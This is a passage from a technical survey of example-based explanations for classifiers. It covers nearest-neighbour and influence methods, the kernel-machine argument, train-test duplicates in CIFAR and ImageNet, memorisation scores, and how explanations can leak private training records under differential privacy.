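Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, which has the best pass rate on both of the tests they designed. But its near-perfect result on the class test is less impressive than it looks, because the score uses the labels. In the final layer, the gradient cosine is the cosine between the two examples' error vectors times the cosine between their hidden representations. Consider an untrained network that gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1. The cosine between two error vectors is then 1 if the examples have the same label and −1/9 if they have different labels. In many networks, hidden representations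 contain no negative numbers, so the cosine between them can't be negative. An untrained network of this kind passes the class test perfectly, because every training example with the query's predicted label ranks above every example with a different one.

The subclass result doesn't have this problem. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked examples by their error vectors alone, the pass rate on the subclass test was around chance, so the information about subclasses must have come from the rest of the gradient.

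The influence function did badly because, as with self-matches, a few examples with very large gradients dominated its rankings. The class and subclass tests check whether an explanation will seem plausible to users, who may lose trust in a classifier if the explanation for the label "cat" is a photograph of a dog. A low pass rate doesn't show that the influence function fails to find influential examples, because a photograph of a dog can affect how confidently a network labels a cat.

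Plausibility doesn't help detect lookup, because a classifier that copies labels can pass the class test as often as one that has learned what cats have in common.

The most informative comparison in the table may be between the last hidden layer and the raw input. The last hidden layer does much better on the class test but slightly worse on the subclass test, at 0.636 against 0.644 for the best raw-input score. Pass rates vary a lot between datasets, with standard deviations of about 0.25, so the two subclass scores are best read as equal. Preliminary experiments had confirmed that these networks capture the subclasses, and the cosine over all layers reaches 0.738. The networks apparently represent an image's subclass, but much of that information no longer affects distances in the last hidden layer.

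### When a class shrinks to a point

The training objective does little to separate photographs of the same class in the last layers. Schneider (2023) explains in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* that a network with enough capacity ends training with almost no loss on any training example. Its final outputs are then nearly the same for every example of a class, so they are of little use for telling those examples apart.

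That is unavoidable for the outputs, because every cat photograph must get a probability of nearly 1 for "cat". It isn't necessary for the last hidden layer, since many different representations could lead to the same output, but training often shrinks the differences there too. In the limiting case, called neural collapse, all training examples of a class have the same representation in that layer.

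Just short of that limit, the representation of cat $i$ is $\mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the average over all cats and $\varepsilon_i$ is a small individual offset. If every offset has a length of at most 0.01 and the average dog is 10 units from $\mu$, a new photograph that lands 1 unit from $\mu$ is between 0.99 and 1.01 units from all 20,000 training cats. The explanation is certain to show a cat, but which one depends on differences in distance of at most 0.02. Retraining the network from different starting parameters could easily change the order of the cats. If the offsets had nothing to do with what the photographs look like, each cat would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being shown for an average query.

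Real networks do not reach this extreme. If each group contained five classes, a method that returned a random training example from the predicted group would pass the subclass test about one time in five. The last hidden layer did far better, so its offsets still carry some information about the image. New photographs may also fall outside the tight clusters of training examples, and some of these may have one neighbour that is clearly closer than the rest.

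Even so, other results suggest that individual neighbours in this layer add little. The nearest-neighbour vote on CIFAR-10 was about as accurate with one neighbour as with 1,000. Schneider tried to improve networks by mixing 12% of the average output for a query's neighbours into the output for the query itself. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, neighbours from the last hidden layer made almost no difference to accuracy, but neighbours from before the network's last block raised it by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.7 and 1.9 points respectively.

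Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) illustrate this change in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They retrieve the ten training images nearest to a photograph of a blue car at different layers of a ResNet18. The first layers return images with similar colours and textures, whatever the object. Layer 14 returns mostly cars with similar fronts, six of them blue. The deepest layers also return vehicles that look quite unlike the blue car. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the details of one car to the properties of the whole class.

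All these images come from the same network and query. A user who saw only the neighbours from layer 14 might conclude that the network relied on the shape of the car's front, while one who saw only those from layer 1 might conclude that it relied on the colour blue. Neither set establishes what the final prediction depended on.

### The kernel-machine argument

One argument claims that none of this matters, because every network trained in the usual way is a lookup method underneath. It comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum over training examples,

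$$y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures the similarity between the query $x$ and the training example $x_i$. (A final function may convert the sum into a probability.) Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. If every network is one, the distinction between lookup and learned structure seems to disappear.

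The derivation is short. Let $w$ be the network's parameters and $L'_i$ the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes with the network's output for it. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the total loss. If the steps are small enough for the parameters to follow a smooth path, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output for the query changes:

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i \, \langle \nabla_w y(x), \nabla_w y(x_i) \rangle.$$

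Each training example therefore raises or lowers the query's output, and has a larger effect when the outputs for the example and the query depend on the parameters in similar ways. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the formula for a kernel machine. The kernel $K(x, x_i)$ is the total of the gradient dot products along the training path, $a_i$ is a weighted average of $-L'_i$, and $b$ is the output before training.

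The theorem assumes a differentiable model and loss, training by gradient descent, and a learning rate close to zero. Domingos considers the last assumption a good approximation in practice, because learning rates have to be small for training to be stable. He also extends the result to training on random batches.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object to this last assumption. They measured the gradients along real training runs and found that training with practical step sizes doesn't follow the smooth path closely, which introduces significant errors. They also object that $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the query, which Domingos acknowledges. This is a serious departure from the definition of an ordinary kernel machine, which gives each stored example one fixed weight. A formula whose weights can change with every query is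 much less restrictive.

Bell and colleagues answer both objections, at least for classifiers. They keep each training example's gradient fixed during a step, as real training does, and average the query's gradient over the straight line between the old and new parameters. The resulting sum is exact for steps of any size. They show that for cross-entropy loss it reduces to a single kernel machine with fixed weights if the untrained network gives the same output for every input, which they ensure by setting the final layer's weights to zero before training. The lookup argument therefore can't be dismissed just because the original theorem was approximate.

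The inference from "kernel machine" to "lookup" is weak, and we can see why in a model with one parameter. Suppose the model is $y = wx$, training starts at $w = 0$, and the training points are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. Under squared-error loss, $w$ converges to 1, so the prediction for $x = 10$ is 10. Domingos's formula attributes 2 of that 10 to the first point and 8 to the second.

| | Prediction at $x = 10$ |
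|---|---|
| Trained on both points | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Trained without $(1, 1)$ | 10 |
| Trained without $(2, 2)$ | 10 |
| Copied from the nearest training point | 2 |

The model has learned a slope and applies it far outside its training data. It is still a kernel machine in Domingos's sense, so its prediction can be written as a sum of contributions from the training points. But removing either point leaves the prediction unchanged, because the other is enough to teach the model the same slope. The contributions show which examples pushed the output during training, much as TracIn does, but they don't show that the prediction would have been different without those examples.

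The theorem also holds for networks that use lookup, so it can't distinguish them from networks that rely on structure shared across examples. A network relies on a single example if one term supplies nearly the whole sum for a query and removing that example would remove the prediction. If thousands of cats each contribute a little, the network is relying on structure that they share.

The kernel is also a product of training. In an ordinary kernel machine, an engineer usually chooses the similarity function in advance. Here it depends on the path the parameters took, and so on the whole training set. How similar the windowsill cat is to the sofa cat depends partly on the other 59,999 photographs. Domingos, by contrast, argues that gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture fixed beforehand, which casts doubt on whether networks discover new representations. Whether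 selecting features counts as discovering them is partly a matter of definition, but the selection depends on many examples that the explanation doesn't show.

### Replacing the last step with a lookup

Engineers can also replace the network's last step with a classifier that looks up training examples. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, fine-tune a language model as usual, store its last hidden representations of the training texts, and use a simpler classifier to make the predictions. When that classifier uses $k$-nearest-neighbour voting, the neighbours fully explain the vote.

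They tested this with three language models on two tasks. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement is toxic, and in e-SNLI, it judges how one sentence relates logically to another. They also tried a clustering method, which groups the training texts into two or three clusters and gives each query the label of the closest cluster centre. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
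|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, original model | 80.85 | 82.77 | 81.38 |
| ToxiGen, nearest neighbours | 81.59 | 83.73 | 81.38 |
| ToxiGen, cluster centres | 79.89 | 82.24 | 81.17 |
| e-SNLI, original model | 90.28 | 91.75 | 90.85 |
| e-SNLI, nearest neighbours | 90.39 | 90.98 | 90.23 |
| e-SNLI, cluster centres | 87.46 | 90.91 | 90.73 |

Nearest-neighbour voting lowers accuracy by at most 0.77 percentage points and sometimes raises it slightly, so it can provide predictions with traceable examples at little or no loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues note that the neighbours explain the new classifier, not the original model, whose predictions can differ.

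When two or three cluster centres replace the whole training set in the lookup, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point in five of the six cases. The model has evidently done most of what is needed to classify a text by the last hidden layer, before the lookup begins. The neighbours therefore explain the final vote faithfully, but not how the model came to place the query near them.

Su and colleagues also asked how many training texts they would have to delete to change a prediction. For nearest-neighbour voting on DeBERTa's representations, the median was 211 on ToxiGen, or about 3% of the training set, and 77.5 on e-SNLI. They deleted texts only from the stored examples and kept the representations from the model fine-tuned on all the training data, which they list as a limitation. The medians therefore suggest that a typical prediction doesn't depend on any one stored text, but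 a text that the model had memorised could still affect the query's representation after being deleted from the store. Measuring that effect would require retraining the model without the text.

Dong and colleagues built a similar system for images, called EBE-DNN, and compared nearest-neighbour voting at all 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, voting at layers 16 and 19 was about as accurate as the network itself, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the middle layers did best. The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of neighbours. The stored images, labels and voting rule are the same at every layer, so the differences in accuracy must come from the representation.

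A short list of examples can also result from a design choice. DualView, the method from Yolcu and colleagues, replaces the final layer with a support vector machine, whose prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples at or inside the margin between classes. All other examples get a weight of zero. One setting controls how soft the margin is, and therefore how many examples have nonzero weight. An engineer could use it to get a shorter or longer list of responsible photographs from the same frozen representation, without changing how much the network had memorised while learning that representation.

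## When the training set holds a near-copy of the query

Sometimes the training photograph closest to a supposedly new query is the same photograph, cropped or recoloured. Retrieval is most useful in these cases because it shows an engineer the matching pair. Even a classifier that only copied the label of the closest training photograph would get the query right, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of generalisation.

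### Duplicates in the CIFAR test sets

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, ran this check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained a small network on the training images and used distances in one of its last layers to find the training image nearest to each test image. A distance cutoff would have let in many false matches, so one annotator inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after judging 20 pairs in a row to be different. The annotator counted three kinds of duplicate: exact copies, near-duplicates (the same camera shot, processed differently), and very similar images that differ only at second glance.

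The search found training duplicates for 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100, or 2.9% and 8.9%. (The abstract's figures of 3.3% and 10% also count duplicates within the test set.) Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source collection and called the cleaned datasets ciFAIR. Across six architectures, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the architectures hardly changed.

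The table gives the error rates for one of them, ResNet-110. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 5.26% | 26.05% |
| Only those with a duplicate in the training set | 0% | 2.9% |
| Original test set without those images | 5.41% | 28.3% |
| ciFAIR | 5.77% | 29.24% |

Leaving out the duplicates would have raised the CIFAR-10 error by only 0.15 points, but replacing them raised it by 0.51, so the replacement images must have been unusually hard. There were at most 325 of them, and they produced at least 51 errors, a rate of about 16%. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the duplicates accounts for about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point rise. The rise in error on the cleaned test sets therefore overstates the effect of duplicates, especially on CIFAR-10.

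The low error on the duplicates themselves may not be entirely due to recall either. Images that turn up twice in a web search could be standard views that any decent network would classify correctly. But easy images are unlikely to fully explain the low error, since near-copies were prominent among the training images that Feldman and Zhang found most influential.

### Copies with conflicting labels

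ImageNet contains real cases similar to the hypothetical relabelled sofa cat. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched its training set for copies of its validation images, using representations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They counted two images as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Many of the copies had a different label from the validation image they matched.

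| Match in the training set | Validation images | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet152 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, same label | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical, different label | 778 | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Near-identical, same label | 812 | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Near-identical, different label | 868 | 31.0% | 32.3% |
| All validation images | 50,000 | 80.4% | 82.8% |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that the networks memorised the copies. That is probably right, but images with two different labels often fit two categories, so a network might do badly on them without having seen a copy. If it were equally likely to predict either label, it would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 30% suggests that the training copy shifted the prediction towards its own label. Testing networks trained without the copies would show whether it did.

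Near-copies don't always inflate accuracy. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) trained its largest models on hundreds of millions of images and reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely affected the results. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022) found about 1,200 duplicates of test or validation images in its training data, and leaving them in raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1%. It attributes the small gain to the duplicates' lack of true labels, which fits the result because a network can't recall a label that its copy of the image never had.

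### Copying the label of the nearest text

Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, tested how well copying the label of the nearest training text works on language tasks. They used eleven English classification and question-answering datasets and measured closeness by the cosine similarity between text representations. They took these representations from SimCSE, a general-purpose sentence encoder, and separately from a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the datasets.

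| Dataset and task | Random label | Nearest text, SimCSE | Nearest text, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, filling a gap by common sense | 49.6 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| ANLI, inference written to fool models | 33.9 | 35.3 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| MNLI, inference | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 50.2 | 72.8 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 48.9 | 78.9 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
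| AG News, topic of news articles | 25.7 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 95.5 |

Kambhatla and colleagues treat a high label-copying score as a sign that the training and evaluation sets overlap. They find more overlap in text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as reviews and news, than in synthetic or adversarial text. They acknowledge that the tasks with natural text in their sample are easier, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern.

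They use "overlap" to mean similarity of meaning, which is much broader than near-copying. On SST-2, copying the label of the *farthest* training text was right only 25% of the time, far worse than guessing. SimCSE must therefore place positive and negative reviews in different regions, so a nearest neighbour can supply the right label without sharing a sentence with the query. The fine-tuned scores are even less informative about overlap, because fine-tuning moves texts with the same label closer together.

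Their measure of overlap, InsSim, is the average similarity between an evaluation text $x_e$ and its $k$ nearest training texts, normally with $k = 5$:

$$\mathrm{InsSim}(x_e) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x_i \in \mathrm{top}_k(x_e)} \mathrm{sim}(x_e, x_i).$$

With SimCSE, the dataset averages ranged from 0.52 for a set of yes/no common-sense questions to 0.75 for AG News. Because InsSim averages similarity over a text's neighbours, it is poor at detecting single copies. A text with one near-copy at 0.98 and four neighbours at 0.50 scores 0.596, slightly less than a text with five neighbours at 0.60.

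Kambhatla and colleagues also split each evaluation set by whether the nearest training text had the same label as the evaluation text. On AG News, the fine-tuned model scored 98.4% when the labels matched and 69.5% when they didn't. But they read 100 mismatched pairs from five datasets and found that most involved an ambiguous or wrong label. In one pair, both texts reported that Intel had doubled its dividend, but one was labelled "Business" and the other "Sci/Tech".

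On mismatched examples, the model was sometimes less accurate when the nearest training example was more similar. In ANLI, its accuracy was 60.3% on the 30% of mismatched examples with the lowest InsSim and 49.2% on the 30% with the highest. MNLI, WinoGrande and MRPC, a paraphrase task, showed smaller drops. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model over-generalises from the nearest training example, which would be a form of lookup. The drop on ANLI has another possible explanation. On average, an ANLI evaluation example shared about 95% of its words with its nearest training example, and the two can contain the same passage followed by different statements. The answer then depends on the few words that differ, which could be hard even for a model that does no lookup.

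### Two copies hide each other

If the training set contains a second copy of an example, the memorisation score is unreliable, because networks trained without the first copy still learn from the second.

The hairless cat's score was 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Suppose the training set also contained an identical photograph with the same label, and that one copy was enough to teach a network the label. Leaving out either copy would change nothing, so both would have a score of zero. Leaving out both would still lower the success rate to 30%, so the network would depend on the picture as much as before, even though each copy's score is zero.

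Feldman and Zhang's method of training on random subsets partly avoids the problem, because some of the networks trained without one copy are also trained without the other. If each network trains on a share $q$ of the data and there are $m$ copies, a network trained without a given copy has seen none of the others with probability about $(1-q)^{m-1}$, and the score shrinks by that factor.

| Copies in the training set | Leaving out one copy | Random 70% subsets | Random halves |
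|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The table assumes that training on less data has no other effect. With two copies and 70% subsets, the hairless cat's score would fall below 0.25, the cutoff Feldman and Zhang used to select memorised examples.

A low score could therefore belong to an ordinary tabby or to one of a few copies of a very odd picture. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that low-scoring web texts included pages from one website that differed only in a person's name, even after some near-duplicates had been removed.

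### Reading the whole influence distribution

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each record was a question with a reference answer. They took 1,000 unique records and added 100 others with four near-copies of each. Each near-copy had one random token of the answer replaced. They then fine-tuned the model 1,000 times, including each of the 1,500 records with a probability of one half. The influence of record $i$ on record $t$ is the average loss on $t$ in models trained without $i$, minus the average in models trained with it.

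BLEU measured how much of an answer the model could reproduce when given the question. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of word sequences the output shares with the reference answer.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-copies had about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones, but the model reproduced their answers far better. When asked how the Chilean sea bass got its name, the model repeated most of the reference answer almost word for word, though it got the inventor's name and the date wrong. Someone who used self-influence to decide which records were at risk of leaking would have wrongly picked the unique ones.

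The higher BLEU score isn't surprising, since a model trained on all the data is trained on five versions of each of these answers but only one of each unique answer. Self-influence is still correct here, but it measures only what one version adds to the others. If any single version had been enough, self-influence would have fallen to about a sixteenth of its usual value, by the formula above. It fell only to a third, so each version still lowered the loss noticeably.

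Meeus and colleagues propose looking at the influence of every training record on the target instead. For a typical unique record, its own influence is far larger than any other record's, while a record with four near-copies has five large values. They summarise this difference with the ratio in the last row of the table, and report that it separates the two groups more clearly than self-influence does.

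They also tried this on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, where nobody had planted copies, again with 1,000 trained networks. Among the images with above-median self-influence, the lowest ratio belonged to one with a self-influence of 0.6680. A visibly near-identical image had an influence of 0.6681 on it, so under this score the image wasn't its own closest match. The images with the next five lowest ratios also had near-copies. These six hand-checked pairs show that the method can find duplicates, but they don't show how many it misses.

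The restriction to images with high self-influence matters because all influences on an ordinary tabby are close to zero, so their ratio could also easily be near one. The random subsets matter too, because with random halves each copy in the hairless-cat pair has an influence of 0.34 on itself and on the other, which makes the pair stand out. If the engineer left out one photograph at a time, all these influences would be zero, and the full distribution would be as uninformative as self-influence.

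### Mirror images, other angles and other cats

The number of duplicates in a test set depends on how a duplicate is defined. Barz and Denzler found 286 in CIFAR-10, while *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) found about 800 by counting any two images of the same object in the same pose. A poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), reports at least 192 more duplicates in ciFAIR-10, the version Barz and Denzler had already cleaned.

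Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a grey cat on a sofa, and an engineer tests the network on three other photographs. The first is a mirror image of the training photograph, the second shows the same cat from behind a minute later, and the third shows a different grey cat on a different sofa.

The mirrored photograph is a near-copy because it comes from the same camera shot, though software can still miss it. CLIP handled mirrored images well when Ramos and colleagues looked only for the best match, but with a similarity cutoff of 0.95 they detected only 16% of the copies they had altered in various ways.

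The view from behind is harder to classify. It fails the same-pose rule, and Barz and Denzler's annotator would probably have called it different. Yet many of the pairs that Ramos and colleagues counted as near-identical showed one person or object in different poses. Whether the photograph is a fair test depends on what the engineer wants to claim. If the network controls a cat flap and has to recognise the household's own cat, she should test it on new views of that cat. But the photograph is a poor test of whether the network recognises cats in general, because the network could match the sofa or the collar.

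The different cat is a fair test by all these definitions, but the prediction may still depend on one training example. If the two grey cats were hairless instead, the network may label the second correctly only because it trained on the first. Most of Feldman and Zhang's influential pairs were of this kind. Under Feldman's theory, this is useful generalisation, but it isn't learned structure, because it would be lost if that one example were removed. Conversely, the prediction may hardly depend on a near-copy such as a mirrored tabby, because the network would have labelled the query correctly from other tabbies. So visual similarity can show that a test is weak, but finding out whether the prediction depended on the copy requires a reference model.

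Training with altered copies changes what a correct answer can show. Many engineers mirror each training photograph with probability one half every time the network processes it. Over 100 passes, the chance that the mirrored sofa cat never appears is $2^{-100}$. The network has therefore almost certainly trained on the mirrored query with its correct label, so a correct answer shows only that it fits its training data. Without such training, a correct answer would be slight evidence that the network can cope with mirroring, which it might have learned from cats facing both ways. Barz and Denzler make the same point about shifts and changes of colour. But no flip or crop turns the front of a cat into its back, so this training doesn't change what a correct answer shows for the view from behind.

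Altered copies cause more trouble when a dataset stores them as separate files, because a random split can put the original in the training set and its copy in the test set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of data-centre hardware photographs, avoids this by assigning each group of near-duplicates entirely to one side of the split. It groups images if their perceptual hashes, 64-bit summaries of their appearance, differ from that of a central image in at most six bits, and it normally places altered copies with their source. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had another member of their group in the training set.

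## How example-based explanations expose training records

A nearest-training-example explanation discloses part of the training set to whoever reads it. This matters mainly when the records are private, as when a hospital explains one patient's diagnosis by displaying another patient's X-ray. "Exposing" a training record can mean disclosing it to the reader or giving evidence that the model has memorised it, and an explanation can do either without the other.

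### A classifier that has memorised nothing

Suppose an engineer replaces the animal classifier with a program that answers "cat" to every query, but keeps the explainer, a separate program that displays the training photograph whose pixels are closest to the query's. Training on a photograph has no effect on the new classifier, so all 60,000 memorisation scores are zero. Both probabilities in the score are 1 for a photograph of a cat and 0 for a photograph of any other animal.

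The explainer returns a real training photograph for every query. Each photograph is the closest match for itself and for any sufficiently similar image, so a user with the right queries could see all 60,000. The photographs come from the explainer's own copy of the training set, not from the classifier.

A network can also memorise thousands of photographs without displaying any of them, if it outputs only labels. An attacker may still be able to infer from those labels that the network trained on a particular photograph.

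### Recovering a training set from explanations

Shokri and colleagues tested how many training records someone could collect just by requesting explanations. They used the logistic regression models from their self-match experiment, and the explanations showed the records whose removal changed the prediction most.

| Dataset | Training records | Records recovered | Share | Features per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
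| Dog/fish | 1,800 | 1,790 | 99.4% | 2,048 |
| Adult | 2,000 | 91.5 | 4.6% | 104 |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 81.1 | 4.0% | 127 |

The number of features explains most of the difference. To see a new record, the attacker needs a query on which the records already recovered have almost no influence. In logistic regression, avoiding each recovered record removes about one dimension of the input space, so the attack can recover only about as many records as there are features. The dog/fish data had more features than records, so this limit didn't matter. The attack reached 88% of the limit on Adult and 64% on the hospital data.

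Adult and the hospital data were still vulnerable despite their low percentages. A different approach, which followed explanations from one training record to the next, typically recovered about 8% of Adult and 11% of the hospital records, but only about 3% of the dog/fish photographs. The near-complete recovery of the dog/fish data used hidden representations as queries, so an attacker who could only upload photographs would first have to construct images that produce those representations. Shokri and colleagues think this is possible, because the weights of the pretrained network are public.

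After 1,000 random queries, with ten records displayed for each, the attacker had seen less than 2% of the dog/fish photographs, or fewer than 36. Queries drawn from real held-out data revealed many more, but they also soon stopped turning up new records.

The same records appear in many explanations because a record's influence depends on the record itself as well as on the query. A record whose removal changes the whole model affects almost all predictions, so it displaces other records from many explanations. According to Shokri and colleagues, these are often mislabelled records near the boundary between classes. In the dog/fish data, the most frequently displayed photograph was among the top five explanations for an average of 1,069 of the 1,800 training photographs, while about 1,364 photographs were in no top five. The model may well have memorised the label of such a photograph, but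 it is unlikely to be labelling 1,069 different photographs by recalling that one, so we can learn little about a query from the photograph's appearance in its explanation.

The attack looks for queries on which the known records have almost no influence, so a new record can rank first with only a minute effect. Recovering 99.4% of the records therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised that many, though a model with more features than training records probably did memorise some.

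### Measuring what the explanation adds

In their review of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers often describe the attacker's access too vaguely. They distinguish five ways of obtaining an explanation:

- The service returns it to the user who submitted the query.
- The attacker works it out from the model's predictions.
- Someone else's explanation report leaks.
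- The attacker has privileged access of the kind that developers need for training and debugging.
- The owner publishes a simplified model that explains the original one.

Oksuz and colleagues classify Cohen and Giryes's self-influence attack as requiring privileged access and warn against ranking it alongside attacks on public services. It is the only influence-based attack in their tables. An explainer that displays training records is a simpler case, because its users don't have to infer anything.

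They also argue that the right baseline for an attack is the same adversary without the explanation. They call the difference marginal leakage:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

Here $M$ is the success of adversary $A$, $o$ is the model's prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is whatever else the adversary knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. Many studies change several of these at once. One membership inference attack on CIFAR-100 scored between 0.915 and 0.931, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a version of the attack without explanations also beat older methods by a wide margin, so the improvement can't be due to the explanations alone.

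The animal photographs show how marginal leakage relates to memorisation. Suppose an attacker has a set of labelled photographs, half of them from the training set. Without explanations, he uses the gap attack, which calls a photograph a member if the classifier labels it correctly. With the pixel-distance explainer, he submits each photograph and checks whether the explainer returns the same photograph. This test is always right if no outside photograph duplicates a training photograph. Both trained networks in the table fit their training labels perfectly. On new photographs, the network trained on true labels is right 85% of the time, and the one trained on random labels is right a third of the time.

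| Classifier | Average memorisation score | Attack accuracy without explanations | Attack accuracy with explanations | Marginal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" | 0 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Trained on true labels | 0.15 | 57.5% | 100% | 42.5 points |
| Trained on random labels | 0.67 | 83.3% | 100% | 16.7 points |

Marginal leakage, the membership information that explanations add to what the predictions reveal, is largest for the classifier that has memorised nothing. The explainer reveals membership completely in all three cases, so it adds less when the predictions already reveal a lot. A hospital deciding whether to offer explanations needs to know the marginal leakage, but an engineer studying memorisation learns more from the attack that uses only predictions.

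Explanations can even leak records that were never in the training set. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a user's query from an explanation of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Preventing the model from memorising its training data does not stop these attacks.

### Private training and private scores

Differential privacy is the strongest general protection for training records. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $O$,

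$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

Training with differential privacy limits memorisation directly. Including the photograph of the hairless cat in the training data raised the rate at which networks labelled it correctly from 30% to 98%. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, the rate with the photograph included could be at most $e^{0.5} \times 0.30$, or about 49%. The photograph's memorisation score would fall from 0.68 to 0.19 or less, but the network would probably mislabel the cat.

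The guarantee doesn't cover an explainer that displays real records. Suppose the query is the photograph of the hairless cat. A distance-based explainer displays that photograph with probability 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The inequality then requires $1 \le \delta$, which provides no protection. An explainer that chose its examples at random could satisfy the definition only if it displayed each record with probability at most $\delta$, which engineers usually set below one divided by the number of records.

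As Oksuz and colleagues note, an explanation computed only from a privately trained model keeps the model's privacy guarantee. A nearest-training-example explainer also reads the training set, so the guarantee doesn't cover its output. The always-"cat" program is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, yet its explainer can still display every photograph. Private training also makes the explanation less useful for detecting memorisation, because when $\varepsilon$ is small, the guarantee already rules out that the prediction depended heavily on the displayed record.

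Studies differ on how much private training reduces accuracy. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, fine-tuned vision transformers privately and found that membership inference from feature-based explanations became much less successful while accuracy stayed high. Oksuz and colleagues cite another study in which private training substantially damaged both the classifier and its explanations. Huang and colleagues started from pretrained networks, which may have had less to learn during private training.

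A service could also withhold the records and release only scores for how much each one contributes to the classifier. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) shows that, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, these scores can still reveal whether some other record is in the dataset, because a record's score changes when nearby records are added or removed.

Adding noise to the scores would hide such changes, but these scores are meant to measure the effect of a single record, which is what differential privacy has to conceal. Fu and colleagues argue that adding noise often destroys the ranking, particularly in varied datasets where rare examples have outsized effects. Damping stabilises influence estimates in practice but doesn't limit the worst case. Of the methods they compare, only one that restricts each score to a small neighbourhood of records has a formal limit. *WaKA* (2024) uses one nearest-neighbour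 score both to value training data and to assess privacy risk, which illustrates how closely evidence of memorisation is related to privacy leakage.

Private training reduces memorisation, so the network depends less on each record and influence scores fall. Adding noise to the influence scores of an ordinarily trained network makes memorisation harder to detect but does not change how much the network has memorised.

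Fu and colleagues also distinguish between releasing every score to an analyst and telling one person the score for her own record. Releasing a single score to its owner is easier to protect, because she already knows her own record and only the others need hiding. A patient could then find out how much a model depends on her X-ray without seeing anyone else's.

### Showing something other than the record

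Medical researchers have tried to remove the patient's identity from the displayed example. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires the resulting image to be understandable to people, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the evidence that made it useful as an explanation. Blurring and averaging tend to lose that evidence, according to Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*.

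The proposed method uses a network that encodes an image as three lists of numbers, one for the patient's identity, one for signs of disease and one for everything else. During training, the network swaps one list for another patient's, generates a new image, and incurs a penalty if the other two lists change. To anonymise an X-ray, a second network generates an artificial identity to replace the real one. The resulting image should show the same disease but not match any real patient.

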